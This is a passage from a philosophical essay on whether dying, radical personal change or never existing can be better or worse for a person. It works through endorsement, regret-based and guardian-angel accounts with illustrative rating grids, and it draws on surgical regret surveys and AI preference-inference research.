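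Adding up the columns of Ana's original grid would avoid the empty row, because every Ana who exists has a view of D. L gets 8 + 9 + 3 = 20, C gets −2 − 3 + 8 = 3, and D gets −6 − 7 − 5 = −18. Bykvist rejects such methods because they let irrelevant lives affect the result. In his example, someone would rate one life at 0 and another at 20, whichever of the two she led, so the columns add up to 0 and 40. If there is a third possible life from which she would rate the first two at 50 and 5, the totals become 50 and 45, and the order reverses even if she never leads the third life.

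### Approval from a changed person

In C, Ana is still there to evaluate the outcome after tonight, but with different values. In the original grid this causes no conflict with D, since she prefers C to dying both tonight and later. Suppose again that tonight's Ana would rather die than lead the life of prayer, rating C at −8 and D at −6. If she lives, she will still come to rate C at 8.

Whether Ana's later approval of solitude should persuade her now depends partly on how it comes about. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, quotes L. A. Paul's names for the two effects of a transformative experience: epistemic transformation, in which a person learns something, and personal transformation, in which her core preferences change. Falling in love often involves both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* entry. If Ana comes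 to approve of solitude because she has found out what it is like, she will know something about it that she doesn't know tonight. If only her preferences have changed, she will be better suited to solitude but no better informed about it.

The same difficulty arises in a public policy debate about "nudges", which steer people's choices without removing any options, for example by listing healthy food first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and good reasoning. Paul and Sunstein later objected that the nudge may itself produce the approval. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes someone who prefers to remain childless until the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the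 test, but it doesn't seem legitimate. Pettigrew argues that requiring approval both before and after would not fix the test.

In his book he explains what is wrong with the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it, so I'll do it". Suppose someone is choosing between a bleak novel and a frothy one, and currently has no preference. Whichever she reads, she will get caught up in it and be glad she didn't read the other. After reading the bleak one, she would rate it at 2 and the frothy one at 1. After reading the frothy one, she would rate it at 8 and the bleak one at 5. She should read the frothy one, because the choice depends on comparing the rating she would give each book after reading it, and 8 is more than 2. Her being glad to have read the bleak one reflects only the two ratings she would give after reading that book. Ana will likewise be glad she lived if she ends up in C. But her rating of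 8 in C has no rating to be compared with, because in the other outcome she no longer exists.

*Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (Hawkins, 2019) describes two people whose later approval seems to deserve different weight. Sharon is a painter with recurrent depression, which she has come to believe she must endure to have her gift. A medication would end the depression, but it would also alter her personality, and she would give up painting. She doesn't want it, but if she took it, she would have lasting relationships and work she found just as fulfilling, and she would think she had made an excellent choice. Hawkins expects most readers to agree that she should take it. Chloe, whose life is already fairly good, could have her mind wiped and her personality optimised for well-being. The resulting woman would presumably be delighted, but hardly anyone thinks Chloe should agree to it.

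Hawkins doubts that the new woman is a different person from Chloe, using a case from Bernard Williams in which captors tell you that they will erase your mind and then torture whoever is left. It makes sense to fear the torture, which suggests that you would still be there to feel it. Having a new self in the looser sense of new values and a new life story would not distinguish Chloe from Sharon, because Sharon might have one too.

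Hawkins suggests looking at how bad the transition is instead. Someone who changes radically loses her old friends and projects before she has new ones. Suppose that Ana's first five years in C are worth −4 each while she adjusts, and the next 25 are worth 6 each. C then adds −20 + 150 = 130, which is less than the 150 from L, even though most of her years in C are better. This could explain why radical change is rarely worth it for someone whose life is going well. It does much less to explain why anyone would prefer death to such a change, since C still adds 130 and death adds nothing.

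Some people apparently would. Jeff McMahan imagines a patient who will die unless she takes a cure that changes her as radically as the procedure would change Chloe. He thinks most of us would at least doubt the wisdom of taking it, and many would be deeply opposed. Hawkins's view implies that the patient should take it, because her life afterwards would be well worth living. On that view, a person's good in the future depends on what she and the world are like then, not on what she wants now, so the patient's reluctance does not in itself count against taking the cure.

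Pettigrew gives some weight to both. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the value of an outcome is a weighted average of how a person's past, present and future selves rate it, with weights that add up to 1. Leave out Ana's past selves and let *w* be the weight of the changed Ana. C is then worth −8(1 − *w*) + 8*w*, or 16*w* − 8. D has one self fewer, but Pettigrew assumes for simplicity that every possible outcome contains the same number of selves, which rules out comparing a longer life with a shorter one. There are at least two ways to lift the assumption:

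- If tonight's Ana gets all the weight in D, then D is worth −6, and C is better when *w* is more than 1/8.
- If the missing self keeps its weight and counts as neutral, then D is worth −6(1 − *w*), and C is better only when *w* is more than 1/5.

If the weight is 1/6, Ana should choose C under one method and D under the other. Counting the missing self as neutral also reintroduces a zero point, which an absent person cannot provide.

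It is hard to settle how much weight each self should get. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves with whom we share memories and values, which would leave the changed Ana with little. Burri (2022), in a *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that this concerns only what is reasonable, and that rationality as Pettigrew describes it requires only that the weights add up to 1. Burri imagines Fernanda, who wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that when she retires she will want to give the money to charity. Favouring the self most like her current one means choosing the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give more weight to the retired Fernanda, because her values are morally better.

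A changed evaluator gives better evidence about C than no evaluator would. If Ana would come to love a life of solitude, partly because of what she had learned about it, that is a good reason to think the life would go well for her, but it is not evidence about D. C also should not be rated higher just because it contains someone to approve of it, since a treatment that guaranteed Ana's approval would produce that approval however her life went.

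### Approving of one's own ending

Ana could also give her verdict on D now, as people do when they sign a living will refusing resuscitation. Pettigrew (2023), in *Dementia, decision-making, and changing selves*, asks why such a document should bind the person the signer becomes. He compares a person to a university department whose members take turns as head. The current head may give some extra weight to her own projects, but she also owes something to her colleagues.

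Pettigrew thinks earlier selves sometimes earn a say through their sacrifices. If they saved for decades to build an estate, they may have a claim to decide who inherits it. It is harder to see what sacrifice would entitle a lifelong vegetarian to keep meat from a later self with dementia who asks for it. He accepts that dementia can make someone's beliefs about the consequences of her choices less reliable, but he doubts that it makes her values less legitimate.

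A living will of this kind may overrule someone who is there to object, whereas if Ana approves of D and then dies, no later Ana objects. Suppose she wants her life to end while her work is at its best, and tonight rates D at 4 and L at 2. She can want her life to fit this ideal without expecting to keep holding it. If she lived, she would come to rate L at 9 and be relieved that she hadn't died. In D she never has that thought, but this would be true even if her approval of D were a terrible mistake, so the absence of a later objection doesn't confirm that she was right.

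Her approval does show what she values tonight, if she has thought it through. Pettigrew's book contrasts two people who ask for a priest as they are dying. Bill has always valued facing death without religion, and he asks out of sudden terror. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values haven't changed and that fear is keeping him from acting on them. Brenda converted days earlier, after returning many times to Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and was then in a car accident. Her request reflects what she now believes and values. Similarly, a person's settled view that their life is complete is better evidence of what they value than a wish to die that comes during a bad night.

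Someone with a settled view can still be wrong about the life they are rejecting. Sharon had thought about her depression for years, but she rejected the medication because of a view of herself that she would later have abandoned. If she had sincerely preferred dying to taking it, that preference would have been based on the same view of herself.

Ana's approval in advance can also amount to consent. That may change what other people are allowed to do, for instance by making it wrong for a doctor to resuscitate her. But people can consent to things that are bad for them, as someone may when giving a kidney to a stranger, so Ana's consent does not show that dying is good for her.

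An endorsement theorist could accept advance approval only for D, since no other kind is available there. D then gets 4 from tonight's Ana and L gets 9 from the Ana who would live it, so L is better. If tonight's Ana judges both, L gets 2 and D is better. D gets 4 in both cases, so the result depends on which Ana judges L.

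## Regret and the silence of the dead

The test in endorsement theories is whether Ana approves of her life. Regret is a narrower test of whether she wishes something had gone differently. *Felt regret* is the emotion or statement that expresses this wish. In machine learning, "regret" is also a technical term for how far a course of action falls short of the best available one, whether or not anyone feels anything.

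A theory can treat felt regret as evidence that an outcome was bad, or as what makes it bad. Suppose a man regrets his tattoo. On the first view, his regret suggests that the tattoo was bad for him, because people tend to regret things that turn out badly. On the second, the tattoo would have done him no harm if he had never minded it. The two views usually agree about him while he is alive, but they differ about Ana's death. If regret is only evidence, then after D we lack one kind of evidence, but we can still consider the thirty good years she misses. If regret is what makes an outcome bad, nothing after D can make her death bad for her.

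### Inferring goals from regret

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong became interested in regret because an observer cannot work out what a person wants from her behaviour alone. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) describes a person as a pair. The reward function, R, represents what she wants, and the planner, p, represents how she turns her wants into actions, including all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only p(R), what she does in each situation, and many different pairs produce the same behaviour.

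In an appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong imagine a poker player called Alice who holds a full house. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he has four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are opposites in this hand.

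For any behaviour and any goal, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that goal, even if only one that ignores the goal and always behaves that way. Someone who runs out of a burning house may want to live and be acting effectively, or may want to die and be doing the opposite of what would achieve it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the goal and the planner makes the explanation only slightly more complex. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the explanation most people would find sensible is more complicated than some absurd ones, but the ambiguity between opposite goals doesn't depend on this.

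To choose between such explanations, an observer needs what they call a *normative assumption*, which no amount of observation can supply. Armstrong's candidate is that people's feelings and expressions of regret reveal what they want. He illustrates it with someone who has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. In a slightly simplified notation, let:

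- *a* be how much more she values the sword than the phone, so that a negative *a* means she prefers the phone;
- *s* be how much more she values saying "happy" than "unhappy" after getting the sword;
- *t* be the same quantity after getting the phone.

If she is fully rational, the observer can infer from her words that *s* ≥ 0 and *t* ≤ 0. If she is fully anti-rational, always doing what serves her goals worst, the observer can infer the reverse. The observer learns nothing about *a* in either case, because she didn't choose the gift and, for all the observer knows, her words are just sounds she likes to make on certain occasions. The regret assumption adds that *a* ≥ 0, so she wants the sword.

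She might still be anti-rational, in which case she wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and botches the lie. To make this less plausible, Armstrong would let her do things that change her chances of getting the sword. If she keeps trying to get it and saying that she wanted it, the simplest explanation consistent with the assumption is that she is rational.

Armstrong thinks the assumption is only partly right, because its reliability depends on context. Someone thanking a beloved but formal relative for a present, for example, may hide her disappointment. We could ask people which expressions of regret are genuine, but Armstrong points out in his follow-up post, *Normative assumptions*, that their answers can be biased or dishonest too. He also separates regret about outcomes from regret about one's own decisions. A person who wishes for the other gift reveals something about her goals,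 while one who asks "Why didn't I stop to think?" sees a fault in her planning.

Armstrong regards a normative assumption as part of the definition of what a person wants, since no observation could confirm it. But when he asks whether someone's regret is genuine, he seems to treat the regret as evidence of something else. Treating regret as evidence is safer, because people can be free of regret without getting what they want. Someone who is dead, or who never learns that there was a sword, can't regret missing it. Armstrong warns that we need to balance the regret assumption with others, "lest we simply create a regret-minimiser".

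### Three ways to score an empty row

Armstrong's warning does not mention death, but we can work out what a regret-minimiser would do with Ana. From any standpoint that contains ratings, define:

*regret score of an outcome = the highest rating in its row − the rating of the outcome itself*

In Ana's original grid, L and C both score 0, because each later Ana prefers the life she has. Suppose instead that each of them would rather have had the other's life:

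| Standpoint | L | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana later, in L | 5 | 7 | −7 |
| Ana later, in C | 8 | 6 | −5 |
| Ana later, in D | | | |

L now scores 7 − 5 = 2, and C scores 8 − 6 = 2. D has no score because its row contains no ratings.

If we count silence as zero regret, D wins, even though it comes last in both of the existing rows. Ana would then die to avoid mildly wishing that she had led a different life. She regrets nothing after D, but a regret score of zero, like a rating of zero, requires someone to hold the attitude.

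We could instead count silence as the largest possible regret, which is 20 if ratings run from −10 to 10. D then ranks below L and C, as most people would want, but it also ranks below almost every other option. Suppose Ana's only options are D and the life of constant pain. While living that life, she would rate it at −8 and D at −3, so the painful life has a regret of −3 − (−8) = 5, while D has a regret of 20. The rule therefore ranks the painful life above D, even though Ana, while living it, would think it better to have died.

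A smaller penalty might work better. If D scores 4, Ana should live when the alternative to D is L and die when it is constant pain. But we chose 4 to get the answers we already wanted. The penalty measures how bad dying is compared with regretting one's life, and we can't determine that from facts about regret.

The remaining option is to treat silence as no data. L and C then tie, and D has no rank. This requires no assumptions about Ana's attitudes after her death, but it can't guide a choice between L and D. It can also lead to bad choices when death is only a risk, because any average of the scores then covers only the people who survive.

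### Surveys that leave out the dead

Researchers who ask patients whether they regret an operation face the same choice. Suppose that 1,000 people have an operation, 100 of them die, and 45 of the 900 survivors regret having it. Among survivors, the rate of regret is 45 ÷ 900, or 5%. If we count the dead as having no regrets, the rate is 4.5%, and if we count them all as regretting it, the rate is 14.5%. The way we count matters even more if we compare this operation with one that kills 300 people out of 1,000 and leaves 21 of the 700 survivors with regrets:

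| How the dead count | 100 deaths | 300 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5% | 3% |
| As having no regrets | 4.5% | 2.1% |
| As regretting the operation | 14.5% | 32.1% |

The operation that kills three times as many people looks better under the first two methods. The third method avoids this but probably overstates regret, because some of the patients who died may have known the risks and thought the operation was their best chance, and might have stood by that choice.

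*Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death* distinguishes missing data, which exist but were not collected, from data after a death, which are undefined. If the 100 patients had merely lost their questionnaires, they would still have opinions, and better research could find the true rate for the first operation somewhere between 4.5% and 14.5%. But these patients died, so no follow-up could discover what they think of their operations a year later.

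Published studies deal with this in different ways. *Patient perspective on pre-operative communication*, a survey of people who had operations for cancers of the digestive system, did not include patients who had died or whose cancer had returned, and acknowledges that its results may therefore overestimate patients' satisfaction with the decision. The *Statistical analysis plan for the PRO B study*, a trial of symptom monitoring in advanced breast cancer, instead gives patients who die the worst-case value on its questionnaires. The questionnaires measure how patients are doing rather than regret, but the method is the same as giving D a large penalty.

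A third approach is to estimate the missing answers. *Frailty and decisional regret after elective noncardiac surgery* (Agung, Hladkowicz and colleagues, 2024) followed 669 older patients at three hospitals in Ontario. Researchers asked each patient whether, given their experience so far, they would still choose the operation if they could go back in time. A year after surgery, 579 had answered, and about 10% of patients said no or were unsure. Earlier studies had found regret in 6% to 24% of surgical patients, a range that partly reflects whether researchers asked about how people decided, what they chose or how it turned out.

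Some of the 90 answers were missing because the patient had died. Agung and colleagues, who were studying whether frail patients have more regrets, filled the gaps with statistical predictions based on everything they knew about the patients, including the answers they did have. They got similar results when they left the gaps unfilled. This is some reassurance about patients who didn't reply, but less about those who died, because both methods depend on what living people said. The problem may also affect frail patients more, since frailty at least doubles the risk of complications and death after surgery.

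The best method depends on the question. Guidance on clinical trials published by the FDA, the US drug regulator, makes this point about events such as death. *Handling missing values in patient-reported outcome data* lists several strategies, most of which have a counterpart in Ana's case:

- Using only what patients reported before they died means consulting tonight's Ana.
- Asking what they would have reported if they hadn't died means consulting an Ana who survives.
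- Counting death as a bad result in its own right means giving D a penalty.

Another strategy considers only people who would survive whichever treatment they had. It has no use here, because Ana certainly dies in D.

Asking relatives doesn't reveal the dead person's view. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* measured regret among people who had made decisions for patients in intensive care. Their answers matter, but they describe how those people feel about their own decisions. For example, a widow may regret agreeing to an operation that her husband would have chosen again.

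Living people can regret that they didn't die earlier. *Older patients' experiences with a shared decision-making process* surveyed people with advanced kidney disease. Of those who had chosen dialysis, 12 (17%) still had doubts about their treatment, compared with none of those who had chosen care without it. One man who regretted starting dialysis said that he "would rather have died back then". But people who refused dialysis and died too soon can't report regretting it. So although the difference in doubts might mean that refusing dialysis is often the better choice, a survey would tend to find a difference in this direction even if it weren't.

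### Gladness and attachment

Even when someone is alive to answer, a lack of regret can be misleading. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She expected to be glad the next day if she worked, and inferred that she should. Harman thinks this was good reasoning. Working was the better option, which explains both why she would be glad and why she should do it. Her gladness was a sign that she had made the right choice, but it didn't make the choice right.

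A 14-year-old who is thinking of having a baby could reason the same way. If she has the baby, she will love it and be glad she had it. Harman thinks that she should wait, and that her later gladness would still be reasonable. It would come from her love for a particular child, who does not exist before she conceives. So a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now, even if the person has learned nothing in between.

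Harman's more controversial example concerns parents who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby. Twenty years later they love the deaf adult he has become, and they don't wish he had turned out to be someone very different. Harman assumes that being deaf is considerably worse for him, which some deaf advocates would dispute. If she is right, people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care about.

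Comparing how glad someone would be after each choice doesn't solve the problem. Harman imagines Mary, who is barely managing with four children. A fifth would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but once she had the child, Mary would find the thought of that child not existing unbearable. She would be more intensely glad to have had the fifth child than to have stopped at four, because people rarely feel as strongly about a prudent choice as about someone they love.

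R. Jay Wallace gives a more general account of the same phenomenon in his book *The View from Here*. His *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace 2016) defines *all-in regret* as a preference, on balance, that something in the past had been different. Ana's regret scores measure this kind of regret. Wallace thinks our attachments to people and projects commit us to affirming whatever was necessary for them to exist. A mother who loves her child therefore can't have all-in regret about conceiving it, even if she shouldn't have conceived at the age she did.

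Bernard Williams had told a similar story about the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family and produces great work in Tahiti. On Wallace's reading, Williams thought that Gauguin's later inability to regret the decision justifies it. Wallace (2016), in *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, rejects this inference because people can become attached to the results of bad decisions as easily as to those of good ones. He also allows that Gauguin can feel pain about what he did to his family without wishing, on balance, that he had stayed. A survey question about whether he had regrets might not distinguish that pain from a wish that he had stayed.

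In a London Review of Books review of Wallace's book, Nagel describes a friend who promises to drive you to the airport but doesn't, so you miss your flight. The plane crashes, killing everyone on board. You can't regret missing it, though Wallace holds that your friend still should have kept his promise. If he had kept it, you would have no regrets either, because you would be dead. Neither outcome involves regret, but missing the flight is obviously much better for you.

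Wallace says that we are attached to life itself as well as to people and projects. If Ana lives to 80 and is glad that she didn't die at 50, part of her gladness may come from this attachment. Her gladness is then weaker evidence than it first appears that living was better for her, much as the young mother's gladness is weak evidence that she was right to conceive. The same applies to C, where Ana has thirty years to grow attached to solitude. But we shouldn't dismiss her gladness entirely, since the things people are attached to are often much of what makes their lives good.

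### Regret in advance

Since Ana can't regret D afterwards, we might consider the regret she anticipates tonight, which could mean the regret she expects to have. Harman mentions a principle discussed by Frank Arntzenius, which says roughly that you shouldn't do anything you will regret. In the second grid, Ana can correctly predict that she will regret L and C but not D. The principle therefore permits only D, which again gets a zero for regret.

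Harman considers a more cautious principle, that you should do something if you would reasonably be glad to have done it and would reasonably regret not doing it. She leaves open whether it is true, since people might have reasonable aversions that make them regret the right choice. Even if it is true, it doesn't apply to Ana's choice between living and dying, because she would be glad to have lived but wouldn't regret having died.

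Anticipated regret could also mean what Ana feels tonight when she imagines looking back on each outcome with her present values. She can do this even for D, just as she can imagine her own funeral. Using tonight's ratings from the original grid (8 for L, −2 for C and −6 for D), her anticipated regrets are 0, 10 and 14. D comes out worst, as it should. But when all the ratings come from a single standpoint, each regret is the highest rating minus that outcome's rating, so the outcome with the highest rating always has the least regret. Minimising this kind of regret therefore amounts to following the present-desire theory. It gives the wrong answer about the adolescent who wants to shoot himself, because tonight he would regret, in this sense, staying alive.

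Imagined regret can still be useful evidence. If Ana pictures dying tonight and finds that she minds most about leaving her book unfinished, she has learned something about what she wants.

We could also use anticipated regret only to fill the gap in the second grid. L and C would keep their regret scores of 2, which come from the Anas who live those lives, and D would get 14 from tonight's Ana, so D would lose by a wide margin. But suppose that Ana has come to think her life is complete, and tonight rates D at 4, L at 2 and C at −2. Her anticipated regret about D is now 0, so D beats L, even though she would come to rate her death at −7 if she lived. This method counts her slight later preference for C over L, but ignores her much stronger later opinion of D.

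## Comparing a life with never having existed

If Ana dies tonight, we compare a life of fifty years with a life of eighty. Both lives are hers, so we can subtract one total from the other to find how much she loses by dying. In another outcome, N, her parents never met and she never existed. Her lifetime total in L is still 350, but she has no total in N because she has no lifetime there.

If we scored N as 0, that zero would be Ana's entire total, so the comparison with L would depend on it. Counting her dead years as zeros, by contrast, made no difference to her total. The grid has a similar difficulty. Ana can rate N at any point in her life, as people do when they say they wish they had never been born. But N's row is blank throughout, so it contains no earlier Ana whose opinion we could use.

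Can it be better or worse for a person to exist than never to exist? Rabinowicz and Arrhenius (2010) call this the *existential question* in *Better to Be Than Not to Be?*. By existing, they mean having a life of a certain quality, not merely being alive. They quote an old Jewish joke that life is so terrible it would have been better not to be born, but not one person in a hundred thousand is so lucky. Freud thought the joke was nonsense because someone who is not born is not a person at all, and nothing can be good or best for him.

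### Why the comparison looks impossible

Parfit raised Freud's worry in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Broome later turned it into the argument that most philosophers now discuss. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, separate its premises. Applied to Ana, it runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that L is better for Ana than N.
2. Then N is worse for Ana than L.
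3. If one outcome is worse for a person than another, it would still be worse for her if it came about.
4. So if N had come about, it would have been worse for Ana than L.
5. But if N had come about, there would have been no Ana, and nothing is better or worse for someone who never exists.
6. So L is not better for Ana than N.

If we swap "better" and "worse", the same steps show that a life of torture is not worse for someone than never existing. This is much harder to accept than the claim that nobody misses out by not being born, which many people accept. Nebel (2019) points out in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* that creating a person whose life contains only suffering seems to wrong her by harming her.

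Philosophers who accept the argument can still condemn such an act. Parfit thought that causing someone to exist can be good for her, though not better for her than never existing. Bykvist (2007) takes a similar view in *The benefits of coming into existence*: we can create things that are good or bad for people by creating those people, but nobody is better or worse off than if she had never existed, because nothing would then have had any value for her, "not even neutral value". On this view, L is good for Ana and a life of torture would be bad for her, but neither is better or worse for her than N.

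Broome instead considers how good the world is. He sets a *critical level* of lifetime welfare, above which an extra person makes the world better and below which she makes it worse. If the level is 100, a child with a lifetime welfare of 160 makes the world better by 60, and one with 40 makes it worse by 60, whether or not either child is better off for existing. Broome thinks that what people call a life worth living is a life worth continuing. That notion applies to Ana's choice between L and D, but not to N, where there is no life to continue.

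### A relation with one member missing

In *The Value of Existence* (2015), Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject the third step. "Better for" relates two outcomes and a person, and they assume that a relation can hold only if everything it relates exists. Outcomes are abstract possibilities that exist whether or not they come about, but Ana is a concrete being who exists only if she lives. If L comes about, all three exist, so L can be better for her than N. If N had come about, Ana would not have existed and the relation could not have held. So N can be worse for Ana than L even though it would not have been worse for her if it had come about.

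Everyday speech obscures the difference. Melinda Roberts writes that it would have been better for a woman called Nora never to have existed, which sounds sensible. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think this sentence compares two outcomes for the actual Nora and implies that one of them, her never existing, did not happen. It would be absurd to add that never existing would have been better for her *if she had never existed*.

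Bykvist defends a principle he calls Accessibility, which is close to the third step: if one outcome is better or worse for someone than another, it would still be so if it came about. This is hard to doubt in ordinary cases. If moving abroad would be worse for Ana than staying, then it would be worse for her if she went. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that in ordinary cases the person exists in both outcomes, so these cases don't justify applying the principle to N. They add that a similar principle fails for preferences, since Ana prefers L to N but would have had no preferences if N had come about.

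Bykvist accepts the point about preferences but thinks "better for" is different because it is tied to well-being, so that L can be better for Ana than N only if she has more welfare in L than in N. Since she has no amount of welfare in N, the comparison fails on his view. The central disagreement seems to me to be whether "better for her" always means "higher welfare for her". Observing that a relation needs its members blocks Broome's argument but doesn't settle this question. Anyone who thinks that L is better for Ana than N still has to say what makes it better.

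In *Being and Betterness*, Johansson (2010) defends the comparison in another way and finds a separate problem with Accessibility. Suppose we assess Ana's existence by comparing the actual world with N, the most similar world in which she doesn't exist. Of the worlds in which she does exist, the one most similar to N may not be ours, and might be one where her life goes badly. A comparison that starts from N could therefore involve a different life from the one we began with. Bykvist told Johansson that he had meant his principle to cover only cases where this doesn't happen.

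Another objection is that Ana benefits from L only if it comes about, and L and N cannot both come about, so there are never two events to compare. But L and D cannot both come about either, so the objection would rule out comparing almost any two options, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz observe. One could avoid this result by comparing how good each outcome would be for Ana, since degrees of goodness are abstract and can exist together. N, however, has no degree of goodness for her, so it still could not be compared with L. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz resist this approach because many philosophers think we arrive at degrees of goodness only by making comparisons.

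### Zeros, possible people and possible lives

Roberts does give the non-existent a welfare level of zero. Roberts says that Nora has no properties where she does not exist, and that this empty set of properties adds up to zero. Matthew Adler tentatively adopts the same figure. With non-existence set at zero, L is better for Ana than N by 350, and a life worth −60 would be worse for her than N by 60.

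Arrhenius and Rabinowicz object that having zero welfare is itself a property, so Nora cannot have it if she has no properties. The economist Partha Dasgupta similarly objects that the unborn are not a class of people to whom we could assign any level of welfare, including zero. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve report Bykvist's worry that if everyone who could have existed but didn't counts as a person with zero welfare, the world contains a vast amount of unnoticed inequality. These objections seem decisive against taking the zero literally, but they don't rule out using 0 by convention for a quality of life that is just as good as no life.

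Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use the zero in this second way. They agree that a person who never exists has no welfare, but they deny that nothing can be better or worse for her. Admiral Nelson might have had another son with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar. In their view, we can describe this son and the great life he would have had, and say that it is worse for him that he was never born. They think this is no more mysterious than saying it was worse for the Pope not to have married.

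I find the comparison with the Pope less helpful than they do, because the Pope exists and we can point to him, whereas even a long description of Nelson's son might fit more than one possible boy. N doesn't raise this problem while Ana is alive to be the subject of the comparison.

Greaves and Cusbert (2022) argue in *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* that the assumption behind Broome's argument would rule out far too much. Connie does not actually exist, but she would have a welfare of 20 in one possible outcome and 10 in another. All sides want to say that the first is better for her. If an outcome can be better only for someone who exists, that claim is false, because Connie does not exist. And if rankings also cannot vary with which outcome comes about, then no outcome could be better or worse than another for anyone whose existence was not guaranteed, including Ana.

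Greaves and Cusbert suggest that "better for Connie" compares two lives, the way things would go for her in one outcome and the way they would go in the other. Connie herself is not one of the things compared, so her absence doesn't prevent the comparison. A sceptic will answer that there is no way things go for Ana in N, since nothing happens to her there. Greaves and Cusbert can allow for that answer. They conclude only that metaphysics does not rule out existing being better than never existing. That seems right, and it means we have to decide whether existing can be better by thinking about what is good for people.

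### Nebel's asymmetry

Many people would say that we should avoid creating a miserable child for the child's sake, but that we have no reason to create a happy child for that child's sake. Nebel offers a view that fits both judgments. On this view, a bad life is worse for a person than never existing, but a good life is *incommensurable* with never existing, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good for the person.

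The table sets this view beside the others. The last column matters if N comes about and Ana never lives.

| Position | Good life compared with none | Bad life compared with none | If she never exists, does the ranking still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The non-existent have zero welfare | Better | Worse | Yes |
| No comparison | None | None | There is no ranking |
| Comparison only for someone who exists | Better | Worse | No |
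| Comparison for possible people too | Better | Worse | Yes |
| Comparison between possible lives | Open | Open | Yes, if there is a ranking |
| Only bad lives compare | Incommensurable | Worse | Open |

Nebel's explanation begins with conditional desires. Like McDaniel and Bradley, he thinks such a desire is cancelled, not frustrated, if its condition is never met. Suppose Ana wants to scratch her nose if it itches. It makes sense for her to prefer having no itch to having one she can't scratch, but she need not prefer having an itch she can scratch to having no itch.

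Nebel thinks goods can be conditional too. Friendship may be good for a person only if she has the capacity to love, which would explain why we don't feel sorry for rocks because they have no friends. If everything good for a person depends on some condition that requires her to exist, then a good life satisfies these conditional goods, a miserable life frustrates them, and never existing cancels them. Cancellation is better than frustration but no worse than satisfaction, which gives Nebel his asymmetry: never existing is better than a miserable life but no worse than a good one.

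He supports the idea with a case about early death. An asteroid may kill everyone tomorrow, including Addie, who is 20, and Ziggy, a newly conceived embryo. If it misses, both will live happily until they are 80. If each happy year is worth 5 units of well-being, Ziggy would lose 400 by dying and Addie 300, but many people think death would be worse for Addie. If both would instead have been miserable until 80, death seems to do more good for Ziggy, because it spares him twenty more years of suffering than it spares Addie.

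McMahan's discount for weak psychological ties gives the expected answer when the futures are happy. It is less plausible when they are miserable, because Ziggy, an embryo, has equally weak ties to his future suffering, so escaping it should matter less for him than for Addie. Nebel says that most important goods depend on capacities or attitudes that an embryo does not yet have. Dying cancels these goods for Ziggy, which is better than having them frustrated but no worse than having them satisfied. Someone who thinks that any pleasure is unconditionally good will reject this account, but Nebel expects them to reject the judgments about Ziggy and Addie too.

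An obvious objection to his view is that it seems to imply that nearly every life is worse than never existing, and that we should stop having children. Even a wonderful life includes some frustrations. On his view, each frustration makes that life worse in one way than never existing, and nothing in the life makes it better in any way.

Nebel replies that something can be worse in one way and better in none without being worse overall. If there are incommensurable values, reasoning like that can go round in a circle. Here is his pattern with three people and invented numbers:

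| Outcome | Ida | Jon | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 6 | Never exists |
| Second | 6 | Never exists | 5 |
| Third | Never exists | 5 | 6 |

The second outcome is better than the first for Ida and, on Nebel's view, worse for nobody. The third is better than the second for Kim and worse for nobody. But the first is better than the third for Jon and worse for nobody. Outcomes can't be ranked in a circle, so being better for someone and worse for no one cannot be enough to make an outcome better. This answers the objection as stated, but it leaves open how much frustration a good life can contain before it becomes worse than no life. Nebel says he has not given a complete theory.

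### The guardian angel

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz need an account of "better for" that does not require a person to have a welfare level in both outcomes. They propose imagining that the person has a guardian angel who cares only about her. One outcome is better for Ana than another if and only if her angel would prefer it for her sake. The angel would prefer Ana to exist if her life would be good, and never to exist if it would be bad.

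We can use the angel as a test, by imagining ourselves in her position, or as a way to explain what "better for" means. The second reading is a *fitting-attitude* analysis, on which one outcome is better for Ana than another if and only if people *ought* to prefer it for her sake, so no angel has to exist. The example uses an angel rather than an impartial benevolent observer because the observer considers what is good overall. An observer who gives extra weight to the badly off, for instance, may rank risky prospects differently from an angel who considers only what is best for Ana.

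Unlike an ideal adviser, the angel is not a version of Ana, so she can consider all four outcomes without being in any of them. She would rank L first because it gives Ana 350. She would rank D above N because D gives Ana 200, which is still a good life. C's rank depends on how well the years of solitude and prayer would go.

For the choice between L and D, the angel gives the same answer as the deprivation account. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz say that when a person exists in both outcomes, the angel trivially prefers the one in which she has more welfare. But the angel must already know Ana's welfare, and if that depends on what Ana wants or approves of, the angel has to decide which of Ana's attitudes to consult. If Ana thinks tonight that her life is complete, one devoted angel might respect her judgment, and another might save her for the sake of the later Ana who would be glad to be alive.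 The angel can evaluate D on Ana's behalf, but she can't tell us what Ana would think in D.

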